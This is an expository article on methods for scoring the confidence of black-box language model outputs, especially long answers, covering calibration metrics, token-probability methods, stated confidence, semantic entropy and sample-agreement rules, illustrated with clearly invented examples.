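# Eliciting confidence scores from black-box language models for long-form text

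## Confidence scores, model access and long answers

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how likely a language model's output is to be correct. Language models are programs that write text in reply to a prompt, and developers usually access the strongest ones through an API, which accepts the prompt over a network and returns the text. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, list the common uses of confidence scores: a system can withhold a doubtful answer, look for outside evidence, or send the question to a stronger model or a human expert.

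Researchers built most existing methods for short answers, such as a name or a date, where one score per answer is enough. Long answers are harder to score. If a user asks for background on a medical guideline and gets 300 words back, some of it may be wrong, and the wrong parts read as smoothly as the rest. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) splits the user's problem into two questions: how far to trust a reply with many claims, and where its errors probably are.

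Checking every claim by hand is slow. For *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), two postgraduate students extracted and checked the claims in ten model answers to research questions. The answers held just over 120 claims, and the work took around ten hours, or about five minutes a claim, because the students had to understand the cited papers first. They still disagreed on whether the cited source supported the claim in roughly one case in thirteen.

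The number of errors in long answers varies widely. The same researchers wrote 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and coding, and continued each as a conversation. Outside coding, they counted a claim as a hallucination if its citation was wrong or the cited source did not support it. The best system they tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated in about 30% of claims. On LongFact, an older set of long-answer questions about well-documented topics, models in the GPT-5 family had reached a rate of about 1% without search. An answer with twelve claims would contain three or four hallucinations at the first rate and usually none at the second, and the user cannot tell from the prose which is the case.

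In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact describes asking leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many replies were accurate, but others gave outdated information as current or presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. A claim that overgeneralizes in this way is right for some readers and wrong for others, which is one of several reasons why "correct" needs a more careful definition for long answers.

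### An invented biography

A small example makes the later calculations easier to follow. It is invented: the hydrologist Ilse Varnholt does not exist, no model wrote the text, and the truth of each claim is a stipulation. The prompt is a request for a short biography of Varnholt, and the reply reads:

> Ilse Varnholt was born in Aarhus and studied civil engineering. She joined the Danish coastal survey in 1951 and later developed a method for forecasting storm surges. She received the Halvorsen Medal.

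| Claim | Text | Truth (stipulated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Varnholt was born in Aarhus. | True |
| 2 | Varnholt studied civil engineering. | True |
| 3 | Varnholt joined the Danish coastal survey in 1951. | False: she joined in 1954 |
| 4 | Varnholt developed a method for forecasting storm surges. | True |
| 5 | Varnholt received the Halvorsen Medal. | False: she never received it |

Three of the five claims are true, so the whole biography could get a score of 0.6. That score would be a fair summary, but it wouldn't help the user find the wrong year or the medal. Scoring each sentence narrows the search, but the second sentence contains both a false claim and a true one. Splitting a reply into sentences or claims is called decomposition, and Bouchard and colleagues treat it as the first step of every method they study. The next step is to give each piece a score between 0 and 1. The user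 then picks a threshold and treats any piece that scores below it as a possible error. With a good method and a sensible threshold, only claims 3 and 5 score below it.

### Confidence and uncertainty

*Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty from confidence, although people often use "high uncertainty" and "low confidence" interchangeably. Uncertainty measures how widely the model's possible answers to a prompt differ, while confidence applies to a prompt together with one particular answer.

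In symbols, let $x$ be the prompt and $s$ a possible answer. A standard measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the distribution over answers,

$$U(x) = -\sum_{s} p(s \mid x)\,\log p(s \mid x),$$

which is zero when one answer has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The corresponding confidence is the probability of the single answer $s$, written $C(x,s)$.

A question from Lin and colleagues shows the difference between uncertainty and confidence. A model is asked which city had Zeus as its patron god and gives three replies, of which two mean Olympia and one means Corinth. If we treat the shares of the replies as rough probabilities, the uncertainty is $-(\tfrac{2}{3}\ln\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\ln\tfrac{1}{3})$, or about 0.64, whichever city the user receives. The confidence is about 0.67 for Olympia and 0.33 for Corinth.

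High uncertainty does not always mean error. The Philadelphia Eagles won the 2017 season's Super Bowl in February 2018, so a model that sometimes dates the win to 2017 and sometimes to 2018 is giving two defensible answers. Biographies allow much more variation, because two accurate ones about the same person can include different facts. A measure of spread over whole texts would count that difference as uncertainty.

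When deciding whether to trust a particular answer, a confidence score for that answer is more useful than a single score for the prompt, and some experimental evidence supports this. Lin and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question from four models, on three question-answering datasets, and tested how well various scores predicted which answers were correct. Scores that could differ between answers to the same question generally did better than scores that were the same for every answer. These experiments used only short answers. The distinction matters even more for claims within one long answer, because a single score for the prompt can't show which claims are more reliable.

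The two quantities still get mixed in practice. Some methods produce only an uncertainty score, so Wang and Zhang invert and rescale these scores to compare every method as a confidence score.

### What the user can see

Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and then it produces one of them. The token probability is the figure for the token that it produced. Multiplying these figures along an answer gives the probability of the whole sequence, which is the confidence formula in Lin and colleagues:

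$$C(x,s) = \prod_i \hat p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x).$$

Here $s_i$ is the $i$-th token and $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the product is 0.684. APIs that provide these probabilities return them as logarithms, called logprobs, which here are about −0.105, −0.223 and −0.051. The sum of the logprobs is the logarithm of the product.

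Whether a user can run this calculation depends on access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, take three levels from security and software testing:

- With black-box access, a user can write prompts and study the replies.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, for example the probabilities from which the model samples its tokens.
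- White-box access opens up everything, including the weights (the numbers that training has set) and the activations (the intermediate values that the model computes as it runs).

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses the same three levels and classes log-probabilities as grey-box. Research on confidence scores usually has only two levels, where black-box access provides only text and access to token probabilities counts as white-box. Two levels suit the subject because a user either has numbers from inside the model or has to build a score without them.

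Many users have to build a confidence score without internal signals such as token probabilities. Wang and Zhang report that many mainstream commercial models are available only through APIs that do not return these signals, though what a given API returns changes over time. Open weights do not always help, since many models are too large for most people to run. A user with only black-box access to the model that wrote the answer can still run a second, smaller model and read all of its probabilities. Lin and colleagues do this with a classifier that judges whether one text entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is.

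### Calibration and discrimination

A score can fail in two ways that have little to do with each other. Calibration is the match between scores and frequencies. Formally, a score is calibrated if

$$P(\text{correct} \mid C = q) = q$$

for every value $q$, so that of all the claims with a score of 0.8, about 80% are true. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Calibration Process for Black-Box LLMs*, illustrate the failure with a model that reports 95% confidence in a wrong answer about a rare disease when its knowledge would justify about 40%. Discrimination is the ability to rank correct outputs above incorrect ones, whatever the actual numbers are.

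The following ten claims, also invented, come with scores from an overconfident method. Five are true and five are false.

| Score | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | true | true | true | false | true | true | false | false | false | false |

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a random correct item scores above a random incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five true and five false claims make 25 true-false pairs. The true claim scores higher in 23 of them. In the other two, the true claims score 0.95 and 0.88, below the false claim at 0.96. AUROC is therefore 23/25, or 0.92.

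Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the other property. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sort $n$ predictions into $M$ groups of similar scores, called bins, and average the gap between accuracy and mean score, with larger bins counting for more:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|.$$

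The ten claims fall into two of the ten bins of width 0.1. The upper bin has a mean score of 0.97 and an accuracy of 0.8, a gap of 0.17. The lower bin has a mean score of 0.86 and an accuracy of 0.2, a gap of 0.66. Each bin holds half of the claims, so ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.415, which is very bad.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each score and the outcome, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0:

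$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (C_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better. The false claim at 0.96 adds 0.92 to the sum of squared errors, while the true claim at 0.95 adds 0.0025. The total for all ten claims is 3.86, so the Brier score is 0.386. Confident errors account for most of the score, which depends on both calibration and discrimination.

The method ranks the claims well, but its scores are far too high. Someone who checks claims from the lowest score upwards finds four of the five errors in the first four checks. Taken at face value, however, the scores imply only 0.85 errors among the ten claims (the sum of their shortfalls from 1), so a user who trusts them probably does not check at all.

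This kind of overconfidence can often be corrected. For example, the user could subtract 0.17 from each of the five higher scores and 0.66 from each of the five lower ones, without changing their order. The table compares the adjusted scores with the original scores and with a method that gives every claim 0.5.

| Method | AUROC | ECE (ten bins) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.92 | 0.415 | 0.386 |
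| Scores after subtraction | 0.92 | 0.188 | 0.154 |
| 0.5 for every claim | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 |

The constant score has a perfect ECE, because half of the claims are true, and a better Brier score than the original method, but it is useless for deciding which claims to check. An ECE reported without a measure of discrimination can therefore be very misleading. Lin and colleagues prioritise ranking because an informative score can be calibrated afterwards. That calibration requires labelled data. The subtraction above used the answers to the same claims it corrected, whereas Guo and colleagues require a separate set of examples with known outcomes.

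The middle row also shows a weakness of ECE, its dependence on the choice of bins. With two bins instead of ten, split at 0.5, the same corrected scores have an ECE of exactly 0, because their average in each half matches the accuracy there. Ten items are far too few for a stable estimate, and larger samples reduce this dependence but don't remove it. *VOLTA* (2026), a paper on calibrating neural networks, cites later measures that avoid choosing a bin width by using cumulative errors.

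### Where a black-box score can come from

Without token probabilities, a user has four places to look for evidence about a claim:

- The user can ask the model how likely the claim is to be true and take the number it returns.
- The user can send the original prompt several more times and count how many of the new biographies support the claim.
- A program can turn the claim into a question, such as the year in which Varnholt joined the coastal survey, put that question to the model repeatedly and compare the replies.
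- A second model can judge the claim, or it can learn from answers that people have already checked to predict which new ones are correct.

Many published methods combine several of these. Comparing replies works only if the replies can differ, and Lin and colleagues point out that it fails at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks its most probable next token. They also warn that comparing replies may not reveal errors the model learned from its training text. If that text wrongly credited Varnholt with the Halvorsen Medal, every new biography might mention it, and claim 5 would get a high score.

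## To 2022: confidence read from token probabilities on short answers

Anyone who can read a model's token probabilities can get a confidence score for each answer without extra work. Early researchers usually could read them because they ran the models on their own machines or used an API that returned logprobs, as OpenAI's did for GPT-3. As late as 2024, Xie and colleagues found that existing surveys of calibration still dealt mainly with white-box models.

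The researchers used short answers because they are easy to mark. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) chose question answering over tasks such as summarisation partly because it needs less human evaluation. In TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions used in several of these experiments, the correct answer is usually a word or a very short phrase, so a program can compare the model's answer with the key and give it a single label, true or false. A short answer also has few paraphrases, so the probability of the exact text can stand in for the probability of the fact.

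### Classifiers and temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues trained their own classifiers, which are networks that choose one label from a fixed list. Their main finding was that modern networks were overconfident. A 110-layer network that sorted photographs from the CIFAR-100 dataset into 100 categories had an ECE of 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for a five-layer network of an older design. The deeper network was more accurate, but its confidence had risen more than its accuracy.

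The remedy that worked best has a single adjustable number. A classifier first computes a raw value for each label, called a logit and written $z_k$, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant $T$ before the conversion:

$$\hat q = \max_k \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

With two labels and logits of 3 and 0, the top label gets a probability of 0.95. Setting $T$ to 2 lowers that to 0.82 without changing the top label. After Guo and colleagues chose $T$ on held-out examples, the ECE of the 110-layer network fell to 1.26%.

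A classifier's probability applies to a complete answer because the label is the answer, but a language model's token probability does so only if the answer is a single token.

### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found ways to turn an open question into one the model can answer with a single token. They worked at the AI company Anthropic and had full access to its models, which ranged from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to produce a letter. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse.

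For open questions they introduced P(True). The model first writes an answer $s$ to a question $x$. A second prompt, $x'$, then contains the question and the proposed answer, and offers two options, true and false. The score is the probability of the token for "true":

$$C(x,s) = p(\text{True} \mid x').$$

P(True) avoids the problem of paraphrases, since the token refers to the truth of the answer and not to its wording, but it requires a second run of the model. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. With twenty examples, it was reasonably calibrated. It also improved when the prompt included several other answers the model had sampled for the same question, although this helped less with code and written-out maths solutions than with short answers.

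P(True) has had mixed results in newer tests. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares a score of this type with the summed and averaged logprobs of the answer on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test. For the small model Phi-2, the score's ECE was 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the prompt, against about 0.13 for both alternatives. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, its ECE was 0.32 to 0.34, which is bad, though lower than 0.38 for the average and 0.58 for the sum. Users who can't see probabilities can approximate P(True) by running the second prompt many times and counting how often the reply is "True". *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) includes this variant.

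P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is predicted from the question alone. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and marked them. If 20 were correct, the target was two thirds. They added an extra output to the model and trained the whole network to predict these targets. On new TriviaQA questions, P(IK) separated those the model could answer from those it could not with an AUROC of 0.864. Adding relevant context to the prompt could also raise P(IK). When the 52-billion-parameter model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, its P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% once the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho hall.

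P(IK) transferred less well to other tasks. On LAMBADA, where the model fills in a missing word in a passage, the classifier trained only on trivia had an AUROC of 0.606. Also training it on LAMBADA and other tasks raised this to 0.853. A user would therefore need graded answers to similar questions as well as the model's weights. P(IK) also can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

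Most of these experiments used models trained only to predict text. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested a model that was further trained on human preferences, as chat assistants are, and found its probabilities badly calibrated. Setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected their calibration on three tests. The researchers named calibrated confidence in long conversational replies as an eventual goal.

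### Confidence in words

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to write its confidence after its answer, for example "61%". Their 21 arithmetic tasks ranged from addition to naming a prime below a given limit. They trained the model on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions and tested it on other kinds. Each training answer's confidence label was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question, so an easy sum in a hard category got a low label. The table gives the mean squared error (the Brier score multiplied by 100) of four scores.

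| Score | Questions with several correct answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, after training | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| Probability of the answer | 37.4 | 10.4 |
| Probability of "True", after training | 33.7 | 11.7 |
| One constant for every answer | 34.1 | 15.3 |

The first column shows a weakness of answer probabilities, which are divided among all the correct answers. A model asked for a prime below 208 could spread its probability evenly over the 46 correct answers and always be right, yet each answer would have a probability of about 2%. Stated confidence and the probability of "True" don't have to be divided in this way. The poor result for the probability of "True" probably comes from overfitting to the training questions.

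On multiplication and division questions, which have one correct answer each, the answer's probability did best, while stated confidence was no better than a constant. Later comparisons of stated and token-based confidence also give conflicting results. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that which signal is better can depend on the method of measurement, even for identical answers.

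The model's stated confidence can be read from its text output alone, but training the model to produce it took labelled data and a fine-tuning API, which is more than black-box access.

### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues still used token probabilities but summed them across answers with the same meaning. Their example is the question "What is the capital of France?"

1. Sample several answers and record the probability of each. Suppose the model produces "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1.
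2. Group the answers by meaning. A smaller model reads each pair of answers together with the question and judges whether the first entails the second and the second entails the first. If both hold, the answers go into one group. Here "Paris" and "It's Paris" form a group, and "London" is alone.
3. Add up the probabilities in each group $c$ and compute the entropy over groups:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x).$$

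The entropy is 0.94 over the three separate texts and 0.33 over the two meanings, which have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The lower figure is more accurate because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Semantic entropy measures uncertainty, and the matching confidence score is the probability of the group, which is 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London.

The experiments used OPT, a family of openly available models with up to 30 billion parameters, and sampled ten answers per question. Semantic entropy predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a supplied passage. Counting the distinct meanings gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, the model's sampled answers had an average of 3.89 distinct meanings for questions it got wrong and 1.89 for questions it got right. The grouping step agreed with manual labels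 in 92.7% of cases on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, extended the tests to sentence-length answers. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy over separate texts, and 0.687 for a simplified relative of P(IK). They also introduced a version that replaces each group's probability with its share of the samples. If nine of ten replies mean Paris and one means London, the result is again 0.33, calculated without any probabilities from the model. This version performed about as well as the original.

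### Why these scores do not carry over to long text

The probability of a sequence shrinks with every token. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a joint probability of 0.59, while a 200-token answer has $0.9^{200}$, or about 7 in 10 billion. The difference comes entirely from length, and neither figure is the chance that the answer is true. Kadavath and colleagues avoided summed logprobs for this reason, because harder programming problems need longer solutions.

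The usual correction is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which *LUMOS* (2026) still uses:

$$P_{\text{norm}}(s \mid x) = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)\Bigr).$$

Averaging makes answers of different lengths easier to compare, but it hides doubt about individual tokens. In the following table, doubtful tokens have a probability of 0.3 and all others have 0.95.

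| Answer | Joint probability | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens, none doubtful | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 5 tokens, one doubtful | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| 200 tokens, none doubtful | 0.000035 | 0.95 |
| 200 tokens, five doubtful | 0.00000011 | 0.92 |

One doubtful token lowers the mean of the short answer by 0.2, while five lower the mean of the long answer by less than 0.03, even if they include the year Varnholt joined the coastal survey and the name of the medal. A text with every token at 0.92 would get the same score as the long answer, although none of its tokens is more doubtful than the others.

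Averaging doesn't fully remove the effect of length either. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in translations, summaries and maths solutions by Llama 3.1 8B. As outputs got longer, confidence based on joint probability fell, but confidence based on two averaged measures rose. Translation quality hardly depended on length, so at least for translation the trend in confidence is a bias. Their correction fits a straight line to uncertainty against length and keeps only the deviation from the line. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) describes TokenSAR, which instead gives more weight to tokens whose removal would change the meaning. Both methods still produce only one score for the whole text.

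Token probabilities reflect wording as well as truth. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) showed in *Surface Form Competition* that different words for the same thing compete for a limited amount of probability, so "computer" loses some to "PC". A sentence can be worded in many more ways than a one-word answer, and a biography can also vary in which facts it includes and in what order. A low token probability may mean only that the model could have mentioned Varnholt's degree before her birthplace.

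Semantic entropy handles differences in wording only when whole answers can share a meaning. If ten sampled biographies each include a slightly different set of facts, no two entail each other, so each forms its own group. The version of semantic entropy computed from each group's share of the samples then returns $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, its maximum for ten samples. Ten flawless biographies that differed in this way would get the same score as ten full of errors. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method best suits sentences with a single proposition, and they split longer texts into claims before applying it. P(True) also gives only one score when applied to a whole biography.

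With white-box access, a method can use token probabilities but remove some of the irrelevant variation. In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) distinguish uncertainty about which claim to make next, which words to use and which fact to state. Their claim-conditioned probability aims to keep only the last. For each word in a claim, the method takes the model's ten most probable alternatives, and an entailment model compares the text containing each alternative with the original. Alternatives that entail the original count as the same fact, those that contradict it count as a rival fact, and the method ignores the rest. The word's score is the probability of the same fact divided by the combined probability of the same and rival facts. Suppose that after "joined the Danish coastal survey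 in", the model gave 0.4 to "1951", 0.2 to "1954" and 0.3 to "Copenhagen". The place name starts a different claim, so the score for "1951" is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. A claim's confidence is the product of its words' scores, with function words such as "the" counting as 1. On English biographies, this method had a higher AUROC than the plain probability of the claim's words for Mistral 7b (0.66 vs 0.59), Vicuna 13b (0.66 vs 0.60), Jais 13b (0.71 vs 0.64) and GPT-3.5-turbo (0.58 vs 0.54). The gain was smallest for GPT-3.5-turbo, possibly because OpenAI's API returned only five alternatives per token. A user whose API returns only text can't compute the score.

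## From 2023: asking and resampling models behind an API

By 2023 the most widely used language models were chat assistants such as ChatGPT, whose APIs returned little besides text. To get a confidence score, researchers could ask the model for one, or send the same question several times and compare the replies.

### Token probabilities in OpenAI's API

OpenAI ran two text interfaces in 2023. The older one, completions, could return logprobs for up to five tokens at each position, but the newer chat interface returned none. In the forum thread *Is `logprobs` being deprecated*, a developer pointed out that the chat interface was the only way to use GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *Logprobs in ChatCompletion?*, another developer complained that a solution that used logprobs to process a fine-tuned model's output no longer worked.

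At its developer conference in November 2023, OpenAI announced that logprobs would come to the chat interface soon. Requests for them still failed at first, according to the thread *Accessing logprob from API*. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2023) for its TypeScript library lists the feature on 17 December. OpenAI's guide *Using logprobs* (2023), from three days later, describes two settings. One returns the logprob of every token in the reply, and the other also returns as many as five of the most probable tokens at each position.

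The new access covered only five alternatives from a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, and it was not available for fine-tuned models at first. It also depended on where the model ran. In June 2024, Pathak (2024), a user of Microsoft's Azure cloud, reported in *Does gpt-4-1106-preview support logprobs?* that a GPT-4 deployment connected to a search index rejected the logprobs setting, although Microsoft's documentation listed it. That is one user's report, but it shows why a method that needs logprobs may not work with every way of accessing the same model. APIs changed again from 2025.

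OpenAI's guide also warns that the probability of a model's answer measures certainty in the classification, not whether the classification is correct. Its example gives a model an article about Ada Lovelace and asks whether the article has enough information to answer a question fully. The model replied "True" with a probability of 99.59% for a question about the concepts she developed with Charles Babbage, which the article covers only in part.

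### Asking for a number

Lin, Hilton and Evans had trained GPT-3 to state its confidence. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) skipped the training and asked for confidence in the prompt. They had reason to distrust token probabilities even when these were available, because tuning a chat assistant on human feedback can concentrate probability on a preferred answer regardless of how often that answer is right. When they compared the original Llama 2 70B with its chat version, they found that the tuning had generally made the model's log probabilities less well calibrated.

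They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and the Llama chat model on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and all 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Another model judged whether each answer matched the key. They varied the prompt in several ways:

- The simplest prompt asks for the model's best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it is correct.
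- A longer one asks for two or four guesses with a probability for each. The guess with the highest probability counts as the answer.
- A two-turn version gets the answer first and asks for the probability in a separate message.
- A version without numbers offers a list of phrases from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". The researchers converted the phrases into probabilities with a survey of 123 people.

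The idea of asking for several guesses comes from psychology research showing that people become less overconfident after they consider alternatives. For example, a model asked what year Varnholt joined the coastal survey might give 1951 a confidence of 0.9 if it makes only one guess, but only 0.5 if it also has to list 1954, 1953 and 1949.

Most of the commercial models didn't return token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated the probability of an answer by sampling ten replies and taking the share that agreed with the most common one. The table gives GPT-4's ECE for this estimate and for three kinds of stated confidence.

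| Score | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated probability, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated probability, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Phrase, converted with the survey | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.241 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated on all three datasets. Tian and colleagues conclude that models tuned on human feedback can often state confidence that is better calibrated than their own probabilities. For these models, however, stated confidence was compared with sample agreement rather than directly with their probabilities, and sample agreement takes only ten possible values here, from 0.1 to 1. Using 20 samples for GPT-3.5 did not meaningfully improve its calibration, so the coarse scale probably doesn't explain the result.

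The gain in ranking was smaller. Tian and colleagues measured the accuracy of the answers left after the least confident ones are discarded, averaged over all cut-offs. On TriviaQA, GPT-4 scored 0.950 with sample shares and 0.937 with a single stated probability. On SciQ the figures were 0.820 and 0.843. The difference was large only on TruthfulQA, where they were 0.462 and 0.622.

The result also depended on the model and the prompt. Claude 1's stated confidence was worse calibrated than its sample shares on SciQ (0.265 vs 0.216), and results for the Llama model were mixed. With GPT-3.5, asking for the probability in a second message raised the ECE on TriviaQA from 0.068 to 0.131. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering did not improve calibration.

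### Prompting, sampling and aggregation

Stated confidence did much worse in a study with harder tasks. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 70B on eight datasets, including arithmetic, common sense, professional law and business ethics. When simply asked for an answer and a confidence, the models mostly gave values between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating how people express confidence. Average ECE ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4. Average AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.63, so even GPT-4's confidence was not much better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

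The tasks explain part of the difference from the results of Tian and colleagues, who tested factual recall. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-4's ECE was 0.31 with the simple prompt. With a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got 93.6% of the problems right and gave 100% confidence every time. Its ECE fell to 0.064, but its confidence scores didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones because they were all the same.

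Xiong and colleagues divide black-box methods into three choices: how to word the prompt, how to collect several replies, and how to combine them.

One of their prompts asked for several guesses, as Tian and colleagues had done. Another, called self-probing, showed the model a question and a proposed answer in a new chat and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. A third asked for a confidence in each reasoning step, and the researchers multiplied the values. Self-probing had the most consistent advantage for GPT-4, while asking for several guesses worked best for GPT-3.5. Telling the model that it was "a cautious GPT" made little difference.

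Better calibration can come with worse answers. On GSM8K, asking GPT-3.5 for several guesses reduced its ECE from 0.66 to 0.20, but it got only 23% of the problems right, compared with 80% when it reasoned step by step.

The researchers collected several replies by repeating the same prompt, paraphrasing the question, or adding a misleading hint such as "I think the answer should be" followed by a random answer. They used GPT-3.5 with step-by-step reasoning and measured how often five replies agreed. Averaged over five datasets, plain repetition had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.56 for the confidence stated in one reply. Paraphrases and misleading hints were both close to 0.70. The largest gain was in arithmetic, where AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.93. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, it rose only from 0.60 to 0.61. Agreement is probably less informative for yes-or-no questions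 because all wrong answers to one are the same, whereas wrong answers to a maths problem can differ.

The simplest way to combine $M$ replies is sample agreement. If $\tilde Y$ is the answer to score and $\hat Y_i$ is the answer in reply $i$,

$$C_{\text{agree}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\{\hat Y_i = \tilde Y\},$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. A weighted version, which Xiong and colleagues call Avg-Conf, also uses the stated confidence $C_i$ of each reply:

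$$C_{\text{avg}} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}\{\hat Y_i = \tilde Y\}\, C_i}{\sum_i C_i}.$$

Suppose five replies give the year of Varnholt's move to the coastal survey as 1951, 1951, 1951, 1954 and 1954, with stated confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Sample agreement for 1951 is 3/5, or 0.6. Weighting each reply by its stated confidence raises the score to 2.6/3.9, or 0.67, because the 1951 replies have higher confidences.

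A third rule, Pair-Rank, ignores the stated numbers and uses only the order of the guesses when each reply lists several. It looks for the probabilities $P$ that best explain these orders, on the assumption that answer $u$ comes before answer $v$ with probability

$$\frac{P(u)}{P(u)+P(v)}.$$

If there are only two candidate years and four of five replies list 1951 first, the best fit gives 1951 a probability of 0.8.

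Pair-Rank had an average ECE of 0.069 for GPT-4 across six datasets, compared with 0.120 for sample agreement. Its lowest ECE, 0.028, came from a single dataset of sports questions. The weighted score had the best AUROC on five of the six datasets, but its AUROC on GSM8K was 0.41, worse than chance. On average, the three rules ranked answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.68, so better calibration had again done little to improve discrimination.

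Xiong and colleagues also compared stated confidence with token probabilities from GPT-3, which was still available through the older interface. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.522 and token probabilities had 0.605, a gap they call narrow. Both scores are poor, so the gap is narrow more because token probabilities are weak on these tasks than because stated confidence is strong.

Newer models have replaced every model tested in the two studies, and Tian and colleagues already described Claude 1 as deprecated. The exact figures are of historical interest, but many later methods still use the same prompts and combination rules.

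### Partial agreement between short answers

Measuring agreement between samples requires deciding whether two answers match. Lin and colleagues allow degrees of similarity. They sample $m$ answers to a question and use an entailment classifier to estimate the probability that each answer entails each of the others. The similarity of two answers can be computed by averaging the probabilities in the two directions. If "Olympia" entails "It was Olympia" with probability 0.95 and the reverse has probability 0.85, their similarity is 0.9.

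The table applies this to the earlier question about the patron city of Zeus, with invented similarities.

| | "Olympia" | "It was Olympia" | "Corinth" | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Olympia" | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| "It was Olympia" | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| "Corinth" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.2 |

Let $S$ be the matrix of similarities. The simplest measure, Deg, is one minus the average entry:

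$$U_{\text{Deg}} = 1 - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}.$$

Here it is $1 - 5.2/9$, or 0.42. It would be 0 if all three answers were equivalent. Dividing each row sum by $m$ gives each answer's confidence score, which is 0.67 for either version of Olympia and 0.40 for Corinth. Corinth's score is higher than the 0.33 that sample agreement would give because the classifier rated it slightly similar to the other answers.

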